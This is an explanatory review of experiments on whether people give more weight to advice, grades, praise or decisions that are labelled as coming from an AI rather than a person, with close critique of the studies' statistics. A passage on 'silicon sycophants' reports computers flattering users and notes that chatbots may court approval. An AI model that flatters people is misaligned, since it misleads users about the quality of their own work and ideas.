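People who ask an AI about an idea are often closer to the situation that Logg and colleagues studied. The baker can't watch the chatbot judge 15 business plans and then see which shops survived, but she can notice other errors, such as a wrong figure for her rent or a street that doesn't exist. She may then discount the rest of what it tells her, including parts that are sound.

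### Harder questions and worse advice

Bogert and colleagues tested whether the label matters more when people are less able to judge for themselves. Across three experiments, about 1,500 participants estimated the size of crowds in photographs. Their advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 people.

In Bogert and colleagues' first experiment, the advice was always the correct count. The algorithm label raised the weight people gave it by about 0.11 on easy photographs and by 0.04 more on hard ones. In the second experiment, each person received advice under both labels, on different photographs, and the label made a reliable difference only on the hard ones. Logg and colleagues had found no link between reliance and how difficult people thought the task was, but Bogert and colleagues varied the actual difficulty, which is a stronger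 test.

Difficulty increased the algorithm's advantage only slightly. It had a much larger effect on the weight people gave to advice from either source, which rose by about 0.15 for hard photographs in the first experiment. The descriptions of the two sources also weren't quite equivalent. "Trained on 5000 images" implies practice at this task, while 5,000 people guessing needn't have practised at all. Some of the measured effect may come from that implied skill.

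In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, and the drop was larger when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's (more than 0.14) than when it was labelled as a crowd's (0.11). People can see from a photograph that a number is implausible, so this resembles the reaction that Dietvorst and colleagues found, though it was much milder. The algorithm label still raised the weight of advice overall.

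### When the label makes no visible difference

Other evidence suggests that the label matters less than these experiments imply. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave more than 1,100 online workers equivalent suggestions from an AI or from a group of peers. They divide the response to advice into two stages, in which a person first decides whether to take any notice of it and then how far to change their answer. People's beliefs about whether humans or AI do better at the task influenced the first stage. Once people took notice, they used the two kinds of advice in much the same way.

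In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) reanalysed these data for four tasks for non-specialists. Participants stated how strongly they believed an answer, saw identical advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and then stated their belief again. People who started with the same belief ended with about the same belief under either label, however strong the advice was. Kovach and colleagues call this result suggestive because it rests on comparing two sets of curves. They grouped the answers by the strength of the advice rather than by task, so a preference for AI on one task could have offset a preference for people on another. That would fit the two-stage account, in which the label's effect depends on who people think is better at the task.

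Kovach and colleagues also raise an objection to every experiment of this kind. To keep the advice identical, researchers have to present a human adviser whose advice matches a machine's, and real people's advice may not. In an experiment of their own, participants' judgments on a yes-or-no question agreed with an AI's only 62.5% of the time, when tossing a coin would give about 50%. The human adviser in these experiments may therefore be unlike any colleague the baker has.

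That experiment gave advice in words, which is closer to a verdict than a number is. Each of 377 Americans looked at 160 photographs of faces and stated the probability that the person was over 21. Participants then received advice from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. They left it unchanged 79% of the time, although the AI was right in about 76% of cases and their own first answers were right in about 61%.

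People moved most when the AI contradicted something they were sure of, and hardly at all when it agreed with them. A simple rule described the average response well:

- If the AI agrees, keep the first answer.
- If the AI disagrees, the new answer is 0.44 × the first answer + 0.56 × 50%.

Under this rule, somebody 90% sure that a person in a photograph was over 21 would drop to 67.6% after the AI said the opposite, and somebody 60% sure would drop to 54.4%. If people responded to verdicts on their ideas the same way, a baker already convinced of her idea would gain little confidence from hearing "this is strong" but could lose a lot from hearing "this is weak". But the participants had no personal stake in the ages of strangers, and people may find it easier to change their minds about that than about their own work. The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether a colleague's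 "this is weak" would have had the same effect. Participants gave the AI more weight if they believed it was accurate, and less if they were confident in their own judgment.

### When people prefer AI and when they prefer a person

*AI aversion or appreciation?* proposes an explanation for the conflicting results. Under its framework, people prefer AI when they think both that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't need personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a human.

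To test this, the review pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies covered 93 kinds of decision, and coders rated each kind for how capable AI seemed and how much it called for personal treatment. The review measured the difference between responses to AI and to humans in standard deviations (Cohen's d). People preferred AI by 0.27, a small effect, when AI seemed capable and the task was impersonal. Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50, a medium effect. In the review's supplement, which removes eight extreme results and reports the combinations separately, people preferred humans by 0.43 when AI seemed capable but the task was personal, by 0.47 when the task was impersonal but AI seemed less capable, and by 0.36 when AI seemed less capable and the task was personal.

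MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. They are reluctant to rely on it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, even though it does these at least as well as people. Jackson Lu, who co-wrote the review, explains this reluctance in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025): people want to be seen as unique, and they think of AI as impersonal and working by rote.

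The framework describes averages, and individual studies vary widely around them. Even where both conditions hold, the supplement's range for the results of most new studies runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so some would still find a preference for humans. When the coders rated tasks by how much logical reasoning they involved, instead of how capable AI seemed, people still preferred humans by 0.20 for logical, impersonal tasks. The coders were not participants in the original studies, so the review shows that preferences vary with the type of task, but not what any participant was thinking.

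The review found stronger appreciation of AI advice in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. In a recent example from Maier and colleagues, participants preferred an LLM's advice about a charitable donation to a human's, but gave similar amounts after LLM advice, human advice or no advice.

The newest study in the review dates from 2022, so it mostly covers reactions to AI before the public had used chatbots. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, of 0.21. They say this aversion changes quickly, depends on what researchers call the AI and what it is for, and often results from how researchers study it. If more people now think AI is capable, the first condition will hold for more tasks than it did in 2022. The second may not have changed as much, because wanting personal attention doesn't depend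 on how capable the AI is.

### A proof, a business plan and a poem

The review is mostly about which source people prefer, so applying it to verdicts on ideas involves some guesswork. A mathematical proof is the simplest case, because its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it and few people would want personal treatment from whoever checks it. The framework predicts that a student will give an AI's verdict more weight than a classmate's if she thinks the AI is better at mathematics. If the findings on crowd photographs apply here, she will rely on the AI more when the proof is too hard for her to follow. If she understands the proof well enough to catch the AI approving a false step, the studies of the business-school model suggest she will lose confidence in it faster than in a classmate who made the same mistake.

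A business plan contains both kinds of question. Estimating how many loaves a shop on that corner would sell is close to the sales forecasts for which people prefer AI. Whether this baker would be happy running two shops depends on her health, her family and how she feels about getting up at four. She might reasonably give more weight to the chatbot's sales figures than to her colleague's, and less weight to its conclusion than to her colleague's, although a verdict of "this is strong" covers both.

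Whose work is being judged also matters. MIT Sloan notes that a recruiter may see sorting job applications as impersonal work, while applicants see their own applications as very personal. Similarly, a bank officer with a hundred business plans to read may welcome an AI's ranking of them, while a baker who wrote one of the plans may feel that the ranking misses what is special about hers. People asking about their own ideas are in the applicant's position, so studies in which participants judge strangers may overstate how much weight people would give an AI's judgment of their own ideas.

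For a poem, both conditions probably fail for many people. They may doubt that an AI can judge poetry, and a poem is often about the writer's own life. The framework therefore predicts that a poet will give more weight to a friend's opinion, but this depends on what the poet asks. Answering "Will the readers of this magazine like it?" means forecasting other people's taste, much like predicting which songs will climb the chart, and people gave more weight to advice on the song forecasts when it was labelled as an algorithm's. No later result can settle "Is it any good?", so a poet who dislikes the answer can easily decide that a machine wouldn't know.

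## Teachers correcting a wrong grade from an AI or a colleague

Automation bias concerns cases where people have contrary evidence at hand, whereas people guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph have little to check an adviser's number against. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a classic early test in 1999, in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. Half had only their instruments, and half also had a computer aid that prompted them when they needed to act. The researchers warned the students with the aid that it could be wrong, but told them that the instruments never were. In *Automation*, her report to NASA on this work, Skitka distinguished errors of omission, missing an event because the aid gave no prompt, from errors of commission, following a wrong prompt that other evidence contradicts. On six events where the aid gave no prompt, students with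 the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong prompts (65%).

The aid still improved performance overall, with 88.7 correct responses to 100 events compared with 83.7 without it. The students underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. In later studies, Skitka described emergencies to students in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each was. The students showed no overall preference for the computer. She concluded that the students in the simulator had probably failed to check their instruments, rather than checked and disbelieved them. None of these experiments included a human adviser, so they can't show whether a co-pilot's false prompts would have misled people as often.

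### A mark of 5 out of 10

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) compared how 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece corrected a wrong grade from an AI or a colleague. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of its five answers were right. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given this mark, and the rest read that an algorithmic grading system had. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

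The 5 was always wrong by three points. Some teachers saw it on an exercise with four right answers, which deserved 8, so the mark was harsh. The others saw it on an exercise with one right answer, which deserved 2, so the mark was lenient. Goulas and colleagues measured the gap between each teacher's mark and the fair one. For example, a teacher who raised the harsh mark to 7 had a gap of 1, and one who left it at 5 had a gap of 3.

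| Mark already on the exercise | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: 5 for work worth 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient: 5 for work worth 2 | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less fully when they believed an AI had given it, but most of the remaining error would have occurred even if they had believed it came from a colleague. If we assume that teachers would have given the fair mark had they seen no other, they gave the harsh 5 a weight of advice of roughly 0.46 when it was attributed to a colleague and 0.53 when it was attributed to an AI. The right weight was 0, because the list was enough to determine the correct mark. The difference of 0.07, or 0.10 after adjustment, is at or below the low end of what Logg and colleagues found for number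 estimates.

No group marked these exercises without first seeing the harsh mark of 5, so some of the gap may reflect how teachers ordinarily mark. It also isn't clear whether attributing the 5 to an AI made it more influential or attributing it to a colleague made it less so.

### Why the adjusted difference is larger

The two averages for the harsh mark differ by 0.20, but Goulas and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.302. Dividing 0.302 by 1.386, the gap under the colleague label, gives the 22% they report. Using the unadjusted difference of 0.20 would give 14%.

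Random assignment makes two groups similar on average, but chance still leaves small differences between them. Suppose mathematics teachers miss the fair mark by 1.0 when the grade is labeled as a colleague's and by 1.3 when it is labeled as an AI's, while literature teachers miss it by 1.8 and 2.1. The AI label adds 0.3 in both subjects. If half the colleague group teaches mathematics, its average error is 1.4. If five-eighths of the AI group teaches mathematics, its average error is 1.6, so the raw difference is only 0.2. Comparing teachers within each subject gives the correct difference of 0.3.

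In this example, the whole imbalance is in one characteristic, but the real adjustment covered many. Adjusting for subject and county raised the estimate to 0.26. Adding other factors, including age, qualifications, experience and how generously the teacher had marked an earlier exercise, raised it to 0.30. The raw 0.20 is well inside the confidence interval for the adjusted figure, so the experiment provides stronger evidence that the label had an effect than that the effect was 22%.

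### Harsh marks and lenient marks

Labelling the lenient mark as an AI's or a colleague's made no detectable difference to how teachers corrected it. With either label, they ended up further from the fair mark than they did with the harsh one. Perhaps they were reluctant to take marks away from a struggling student. In comments at the end of the survey, some teachers said they allow for illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances, and one mentioned a girl who would be married off at 12 if she had to repeat a year.

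The lenient result is also imprecise. Its confidence interval reaches 0.41, so the AI label could have had as large an effect here as on the harsh mark and gone undetected. Goulas and colleagues report that the difference between the two scenarios was statistically significant, but the two intervals overlap a good deal, and the difference is less certain than the effect on harsh marks.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs during their normal work accepted its judgment more readily when it found no clot. Since that is good news for the patient, the result is evidence against a general tendency to accept bad news from machines more readily than good news. Whether the news was good or bad mattered here too, though perhaps for a different reason, since a radiologist who expects most scans to be clear will find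 a clear result easier to believe.

### A low opinion of the machine

The teachers who left the AI's harsh mark unchanged rated the algorithm below the colleague on qualities including ability and fairness, on scales from −5 to +5. Asked about AI grading in general, they were neutral on whether it could be fair (0.03) and slightly unwilling to let it grade (−1.03). Based on the review that pooled 163 studies, one would expect these teachers to prefer the human, because they thought that grading requires attention to the individual student. Their stated opinions fit that prediction, but their decision to leave the AI's mark unchanged does not.

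Earlier studies also found that people's opinions of advice didn't match how they acted on it. Aydin and Malle's participants trusted an AI adviser less than a human one but found it just as persuasive, and Skitka's students followed an aid even though they underrated its reliability. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all the professional pilots tested in a simulator shut down an engine after a false fire warning from the computer, then said in a questionnaire that such a warning wasn't enough evidence of a fire.

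Goulas and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through teachers' opinions of whoever had given the mark. For perceived ability, they multiplied how much the AI label changed the ability rating by how much a higher rating went with a wider gap. For the harsh mark, the product was 0.218, or 73% of the total effect. The same calculation for responsibility, meaning how far teachers thought the grader was accountable for its decision, gave 47%. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because the researchers tested each opinion separately, and teachers who rated a grader highly on one quality tended to do so on the others.

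A product of two numbers is positive only if they have the same sign. Goulas and colleagues treat both as positive, meaning that the AI label made the grader seem more able and this led teachers to leave its mark alone. But elsewhere in the paper they say that teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in the harsh scenario too. That would make the first number negative, so the second would also have to be negative, which would mean that teachers deferred more to graders they thought less able. The two accounts are consistent only if adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds reversed the comparison of ability. Until that is resolved, the 73% is poor evidence that respect for the AI's competence explains the result.

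The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so the choice may have influenced the ratings, as it may have in Hou and Jung's experiments. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive.

They also propose that harshness makes a grader look competent, which has some support in older research on how people see negative reviewers. Their ratings suggest something slightly different. Averaged over both labels, perceived ability was lower for harsh graders (0.67) than for lenient ones (1.03). Teachers thought worse of a harsh colleague than of a lenient one, but their opinion of the algorithm barely depended on which way it had erred. Perhaps they saw a colleague's harsh mark as a lapse and corrected it, but assumed that an algorithm had applied some rule. That would explain why they kept more of the algorithm's mark despite rating it lower, although the experiment didn't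 test this directly.

### One exercise and no consequences

Each teacher corrected one mark on one exercise. With 1,339 teachers, the study could detect an effect of the label, but it can't show how that effect would change over repeated corrections. A teacher who caught the same system giving 5 to good work ten times might soon stop trusting it, as people did with the business-school model in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues. Every wrong mark was a 5 and was off by three points, so it's unclear whether teachers would treat a 7 for work worth 8 the same way.

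The stakes in the survey were low. It took about seven minutes, no student received the mark, and the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, whether or not the teacher had marked fairly. The Missouri exam experiment suggests that people rely more on the source when the outcome doesn't affect them, so the label might matter less to a teacher whose own student could complain. But the list of right and wrong answers made the error unusually easy to see. Essays have no such list, so a tired teacher marking thirty of them might rely more on the AI's mark.

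The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was largest, at 0.44 to 0.53 points, among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who rated their technical skills highly. It was close to zero among teachers who were older, had no postgraduate degree, worked in the sciences or rated their technical skills lower. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that familiarity with technology made teachers better at catching the AI's mistakes.

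Most importantly, the teachers judged a student's work, not their own, so the result applies best to people who review an AI's judgments of others. For example, the bank officer with a pile of business plans may correct an AI's unfair score less fully than a colleague's. How people react when an AI judges them is a separate question, which other experiments test.

### Radiologists and fact-checkers who relied on AI too little

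The label doesn't always matter to professionals. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors diagnostic advice written by people, but told them that some of it came from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong advice made the doctors less accurate under either label. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more dramatic result from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. All the suggestions were attributed to the AI, so the study didn't test whether the label mattered. Given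 Gaube and colleagues' result, wrong suggestions from a respected colleague might have reduced accuracy as much.

Other experiments found that experts gave AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve.

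Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. An AI then gives her new evidence that is nine times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. She should multiply her odds by nine, which gives 2.25, or a probability of 69%. If she gives the AI's evidence only half its proper weight, she in effect multiplies by three, the square root of nine, so her odds become 0.75 and her probability only 43%. Agarwal and colleagues call this kind of underweighting automation neglect. Kovach and colleagues found it both in these radiologists' data and in their own experiment on guessing ages from faces.

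The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, when both came largely from the same X-ray. A radiologist who has rightly dismissed a faint shadow may take an uncertain estimate from the AI as new evidence, though the AI may only have picked up the same shadow. This helps explain why the AI's estimates improved accuracy when it was confident there was no disease but reduced accuracy when it was unsure. The baker could make the same mistake with a chatbot that has read only her plan. If it praises the corner site for the reasons she gave, she has learned little new about the site.

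The fact-checkers in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) were ordinary online participants who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and earned 35 cents for each statement they classified correctly. When the AI was confident, they would have done better by following it. Moehring said in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025) that people sometimes overruled the AI even when its estimate was 95%.

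Unlike the radiologists, the fact-checkers gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but gave their own information too much. Moehring suggests that radiologists learn from long practice how far to trust their own readings. Telling people that an AI is accurate might therefore help a radiologist who underrates it, but would do less for someone who overrates her own knowledge.

These findings are compatible with the Greek one because the comparisons are different. The teachers gave an AI's mark more weight than a colleague's, though the mark was plainly wrong and deserved none. The radiologists and fact-checkers gave an AI's generally good estimates less weight than they deserved. Neither of those experiments included advice from a person, so people might have given a colleague's estimates even less weight.

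### Doctors with a misleading AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would notice that an AI was wrong if they could see the results of their own decisions. In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The AI was wrong, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

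The doctors treated 89% of the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the first group, which was too high, and 51 for the second. The doctors' attitudes to AI and their ratings of this system's reliability did not detectably affect how closely they followed its labels when deciding whom to treat.

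In the second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still treated 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the rest. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was 0 for both.

Vinas and colleagues had no group whose labels came from a person and no group without labels, so the experiments can't show that attributing the labels to an AI made them more convincing. The doctors had no other information about the patients, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated. It was reasonable for them to follow it at first, but they failed to learn from what happened next.

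Part of the problem is that the labels influenced which evidence the doctors saw. To find out whether a drug works, a doctor has to compare treated patients with untreated ones. In the second experiment, the average doctor left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so the comparison was weak. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average doctor also treated 11 of the patients labelled less sensitive, left 19 untreated, saw similar recovery rates in both groups, and still thought the drug moderately effective. A bank officer who lends only to businesses that an AI has rated highly would have even less to learn from, because she would never see how the rejected businesses would have done.

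## Praise, rejection and feedback from a source labelled as a machine

Unlike the teachers in Greece who reviewed marks such as 5 out of 10, a student who gets one wants it to be high and probably already has an opinion of her exercise. Anyone who asks a chatbot about their own idea is in much the same position as the student. In the 1990s, when computers could do very little real judging, researchers began testing how people respond to a computer's judgment of their work.

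### Praise that people knew was random

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people play a cooperative guessing game with a computer that gave each player one of three kinds of feedback. Some received praise they had reason to think was sincere, some received flattery they knew had nothing to do with how they had played, and the rest received neutral comments. The flattered players rated their own performance higher than the players who received neutral comments did. They also felt better and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Their answers were similar to those of the players who received sincere praise.

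Random praise gives a player no reason to raise her rating of her own performance, because the computer is as likely to compliment her after a bad game as after a good one. A belief that the computer was expert or objective can't explain why the flattered players rated themselves higher, because they knew it hadn't judged them. The increase seems to come from the words alone, which makes it a content effect. Perhaps the compliments cheered people up, and cheerful people give themselves better marks on questionnaires.

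The evidence that flattery worked better than neutral comments is firmer than the evidence that it worked as well as sincere praise. With about 14 people per group, a difference must be around 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large, for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Fogg and Nass could therefore have missed a noticeably stronger effect from sincere praise.

Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer has the same general effects as flattery from a person, but their experiment had no human flatterer, and they relied on earlier research for the comparison. In *Criticism or Praise*, Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf had a computer praise or criticise 134 people, either aloud or in text. They also reported that people reacted socially to the computer, but they didn't include a human evaluator either.

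Mishra (2006), in *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect*, repeated an experiment on human feedback with computers as the evaluators, to look for differences between the two kinds of feedback. In the original experiment (Meyer, Mittag and Engler, 1986), praise and blame had a paradoxical effect on how able people felt. Suppose the baker's old teacher praises her warmly for weighing out flour correctly. She may infer from his praise that he expected her to get it wrong. If he is annoyed when she fails at a pastry that defeats most bakers, she may infer from his annoyance that he thinks she is capable of making it.

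Mishra's participants did much less of this with a computer. They took its feedback at face value and didn't look for a motive behind it as they would with a person. Mishra recalls in *AI's Honey Trap* that they preferred praise to criticism, even when the praise was for succeeding at an easy task. If the baker's colleague praises only the layout of the plan, the baker may wonder what the colleague thinks of the figures, but she may just be pleased if a chatbot says the same thing.

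This comparison is also weak because Mishra compared new results on feedback from computers with 20-year-old results on feedback from people, and the two groups of participants may have differed in other ways. The computers in the experiment also used very basic text. Mishra argues that today's chatbots appeal to the same wish for approval more skilfully. That may be true, but people who have heard that chatbots flatter their users now have a reason to ask why one is praising them.

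### Acceptance by an algorithm

Unlike praise for playing a game, a decision on an application has consequences and usually implies a verdict on the applicant. Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Thumbs Up or Down*, report ten studies of how customers react when an algorithm or a person accepts or rejects them. Customers reacted less positively to acceptance by an algorithm than by a person, but the difference was smaller for rejection.

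Managers had predicted a different result. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that companies often hesitate to let algorithms make decisions because they worry about how customers will react when things go wrong. His team found that using algorithms hurt the company when decisions favored the customer.

Yalcin and colleagues attribute this to how people explain good and bad outcomes. An applicant who gets a loan can credit how well she has run her business, or something else, such as a generous lending rule. People found it easier to credit themselves when a person, rather than an algorithm, had approved them. When they were rejected, they could easily blame the decision-maker in either case, though Puntoni says they blamed humans and algorithms in different ways. An applicant might tell herself that the loan officer disliked her, or that the algorithm couldn't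 account for what was special about her shop.

Puntoni also says that, ironically, people didn't treat an algorithm's approval as better evidence that they deserved it, as they should have if they expected algorithms to be more objective than humans. This counts against the idea that a reputation for objectivity makes an AI's praise more persuasive. People may assume that an algorithm only checked whether they passed some threshold, while a person who approved of them must have noticed something specific about them.

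In one study, participants applied to a country club and were all accepted. The researchers told them that their application had been reviewed by a robot, a person named Sam, or an algorithm that was also named Sam and had a cartoon face. Participants felt better about the club when the human had accepted them than when the robot had, and about as good when the algorithm named Sam had. If a name and a drawing can make up most of the difference, participants can't have been comparing how well each reviewer judges applicants. Many chatbots have a name and a friendly manner, so their praise may lose less of its effect than the robot's did.

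However, these results are mostly about companies. Rotterdam School of Management, where two of the researchers worked, describes the paper as a test of how customers evaluate a company after such decisions. A baker whose bank approves her loan by algorithm might like the bank less but remain just as confident in her plan.

### Bad news from an AI at work

Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me*, found a clearer difference for bad news. In six experiments with 2,794 people, they compared reactions to decisions by an AI and by a human. The human was a human resources (HR) manager in five of the six. In the first experiment, business students in Asia imagined they were interns in a dispute with another intern over who deserved credit for a project. The winner would also get a job offer. Some read that the dispute would be settled by an HR manager with ten years' experience, and others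 read that it would be settled by an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data. They then rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was, on scales from 1 to 7. The second experiment repeated this with American adults and a bonus in place of the job offer.

Participants who lost the dispute thought the decision-maker less fair than those who won, but the AI's rating fell less than the manager's.

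| | Interns and a job offer (177 people) | Employees and a bonus (421 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the manager's rating after a loss | 1.84 | 2.35 |
| Fall in the AI's rating after a loss | 0.89 | 1.51 |
| AI's lead over the manager among winners | −0.23 (could be chance) | −0.31 (could be chance) |
| AI's lead over the manager among losers | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The outcome affected these ratings much more than the label did. People who lost to an AI still rated it as less fair than winners rated a manager.

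In the next two experiments, 886 people imagined that they had caused a car accident while speeding to cover a colleague's shift, and that the company had then let them off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them. The AI's reputation for fairness gave it an advantage only when the decision was dismissal. Choi and Chao found no reliable advantage for the suspension, although it was also bad news.

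Choi and Chao also asked whether people would accept the decision. People who lost when the AI decided thought the decision-maker fairer, and those who thought the decision-maker fairer were more willing to accept the outcome. Choi and Chao multiply the sizes of these two links and call the result an indirect effect. This alone doesn't show that people accepted the AI's decisions more often overall, because the label could also reduce acceptance in other ways. For example, people might find an AI fair but resent that no human had listened to them.

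Participants were judged on something they had actually done in only one of the six experiments. In it, 218 students clicked on dots as they appeared on a screen, believing that either an AI or a research assistant would assess their practice round. However well they had clicked, all of them were told that their performance was unsatisfactory and that they must do five more practice rounds. The students rated the AI as fairer than the research assistant, and those who gave higher fairness ratings scored better in the final round. Choi and Chao take this as a sign that people put in more effort after a decision that seems fair. But the students gave their ratings after the final round, so doing well in it may have led them to rate their assessor as fairer.

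Choi and Chao used the same experiment to ask what made an AI seem fair. In their statistical analysis, the label affected the final score through the belief that an AI is unemotional, not through the belief that it is objective. The two beliefs are different, though easy to confuse. For example, an employee can doubt that an AI understands her work and still be sure that it holds no grudge against her.

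### A warning about biased AI

In the last experiment, 1,092 people lost the dispute over the bonus. This time the manager and the AI had access to the same policy manuals, which ruled out better information as a reason for the AI to seem fairer. A third group also lost to the AI, but first read that algorithms learn from human decisions and can copy human biases.

Choi and Chao concluded that the warning removed the AI's advantage. In a summary for managers, Chao and Choi (2026) put it more strongly, writing that people who read the warning no longer believed the AI was impartial. But the way they coded the three groups compares each group's rating with the average of all three, and not with another group's rating. The AI came out 0.14 above that average, and the AI with the warning 0.01 above it. The three differences must add up to zero, so the manager was 0.15 below. This gives three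 gaps:

- AI over manager: 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29
- AI with warning over manager: 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16
- AI over AI with warning: 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13

Judging by the paper's margins of error, the first gap is probably real, but either of the others could be due to chance. The warning may have worked, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did. Choi and Chao acknowledge that an AI with a warning may fall somewhere between a manager and an AI without one. The general caution in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had no measurable effect, which is another reason to doubt that the warning worked.

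The AI's lead of 0.29 is also smaller than the leads of 0.72 and 0.53 in the first two experiments. Matching the information may have reduced it, but the participants also came from different countries, which could explain the difference. The 0.29 figure is probably the best estimate of how much fairer people think an AI is when it turns them down, because this experiment was the largest of the six and one of the two that Choi and Chao registered in advance.

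### Where the two sets of studies agree and differ

Both teams found that people react more favourably to an algorithm, relative to a person, when the news is bad than when it is good. In the experiments by Yalcin and colleagues, people reacted less favourably to the algorithm than to a person after good news, and about equally to both after bad news. In the first two experiments by Choi and Chao, people reacted about equally to both after good news, and more favourably to the algorithm after bad news. An earlier conference poster, *Fairness Vs. Sociability* (Choi and Chao, 2021), reported that people reacted better to an AI's bad news because the AI seemed fairer, and worse to its good news because it seemed less sociable.

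Choi and Chao suggest that the difference depends on what people have to gain or lose. Applicants for a loan or a club hope for something new, so they pay attention to who is giving it. Employees in a dispute already have a job and a reputation to protect, so they examine whoever threatens these. On this account, the baker asking a bank for money would be like the applicants, and her employee who hears that he won't get his usual bonus would be like the people in Choi and Chao's experiments.

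The teams also asked different questions, which may explain as much. One asked mainly about the company and the other about the fairness of the decision-maker, and people can think a company is cold but its decisions are fair. Choung, Seberger and David (2023), in *When AI is Perceived to Be Fairer than a Human*, studied job applicants, who have something to gain, and still found that people thought the AI was fairer. That result fits the difference in questions better than the difference between gains and losses.

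In an experiment at a Chinese school, Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026), in *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence*, asked 250 pupils, aged 13 on average, to imagine losing four points out of ten on a set of mathematics exercises. The pupils thought the mark fairer, and accepted it more readily, when it came from their teacher than from an AI, which is the opposite of what Choi and Chao found. Telling the pupils that they had lost the points for skipping steps widened the gap, though earlier research reviewed in the paper had suggested that an explanation would help the AI more.

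The pupils imagined their regular mathematics teacher, while Choi and Chao's participants imagined an HR manager they had never met. People may trust an AI to be fair more than they trust a stranger, but not more than they trust someone who knows them. If so, the baker might take bad news about her plan better from a chatbot than from a loan officer she doesn't know, but not better than from a colleague she likes.

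But this experiment provides weaker evidence than you might expect from 250 pupils, because Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned four whole classes to the four versions of the story, one class to each. If one class happened to have a popular mathematics teacher, its pupils would rate the teacher's mark as fairer whatever effect the label had. Adding pupils to each class wouldn't solve this problem, because there would still be only one class per version.

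### A human assistant who was really Claude

Unlike a decision alone, feedback tells people what to change, so researchers can observe what they do with it. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026), 148 adults with little or no programming experience worked through a four-part tutorial on making pictures with code. After each part, they submitted their code and received comments on it. The same AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote all the comments using the same instructions. The comments varied with the code but always mixed encouragement with specific corrections.

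The first group read that the comments on their code came from an AI, and received them after five seconds. The second group read the same but waited a minute. The third group also waited a minute, but read that a human teaching assistant had reviewed their code. An AI normally answers at once and a person takes time, so most earlier studies couldn't separate the effect of the source from the effect of the wait. Here, comparing the second and third groups isolates the effect of the label, and comparing the first two isolates the effect of the delay.

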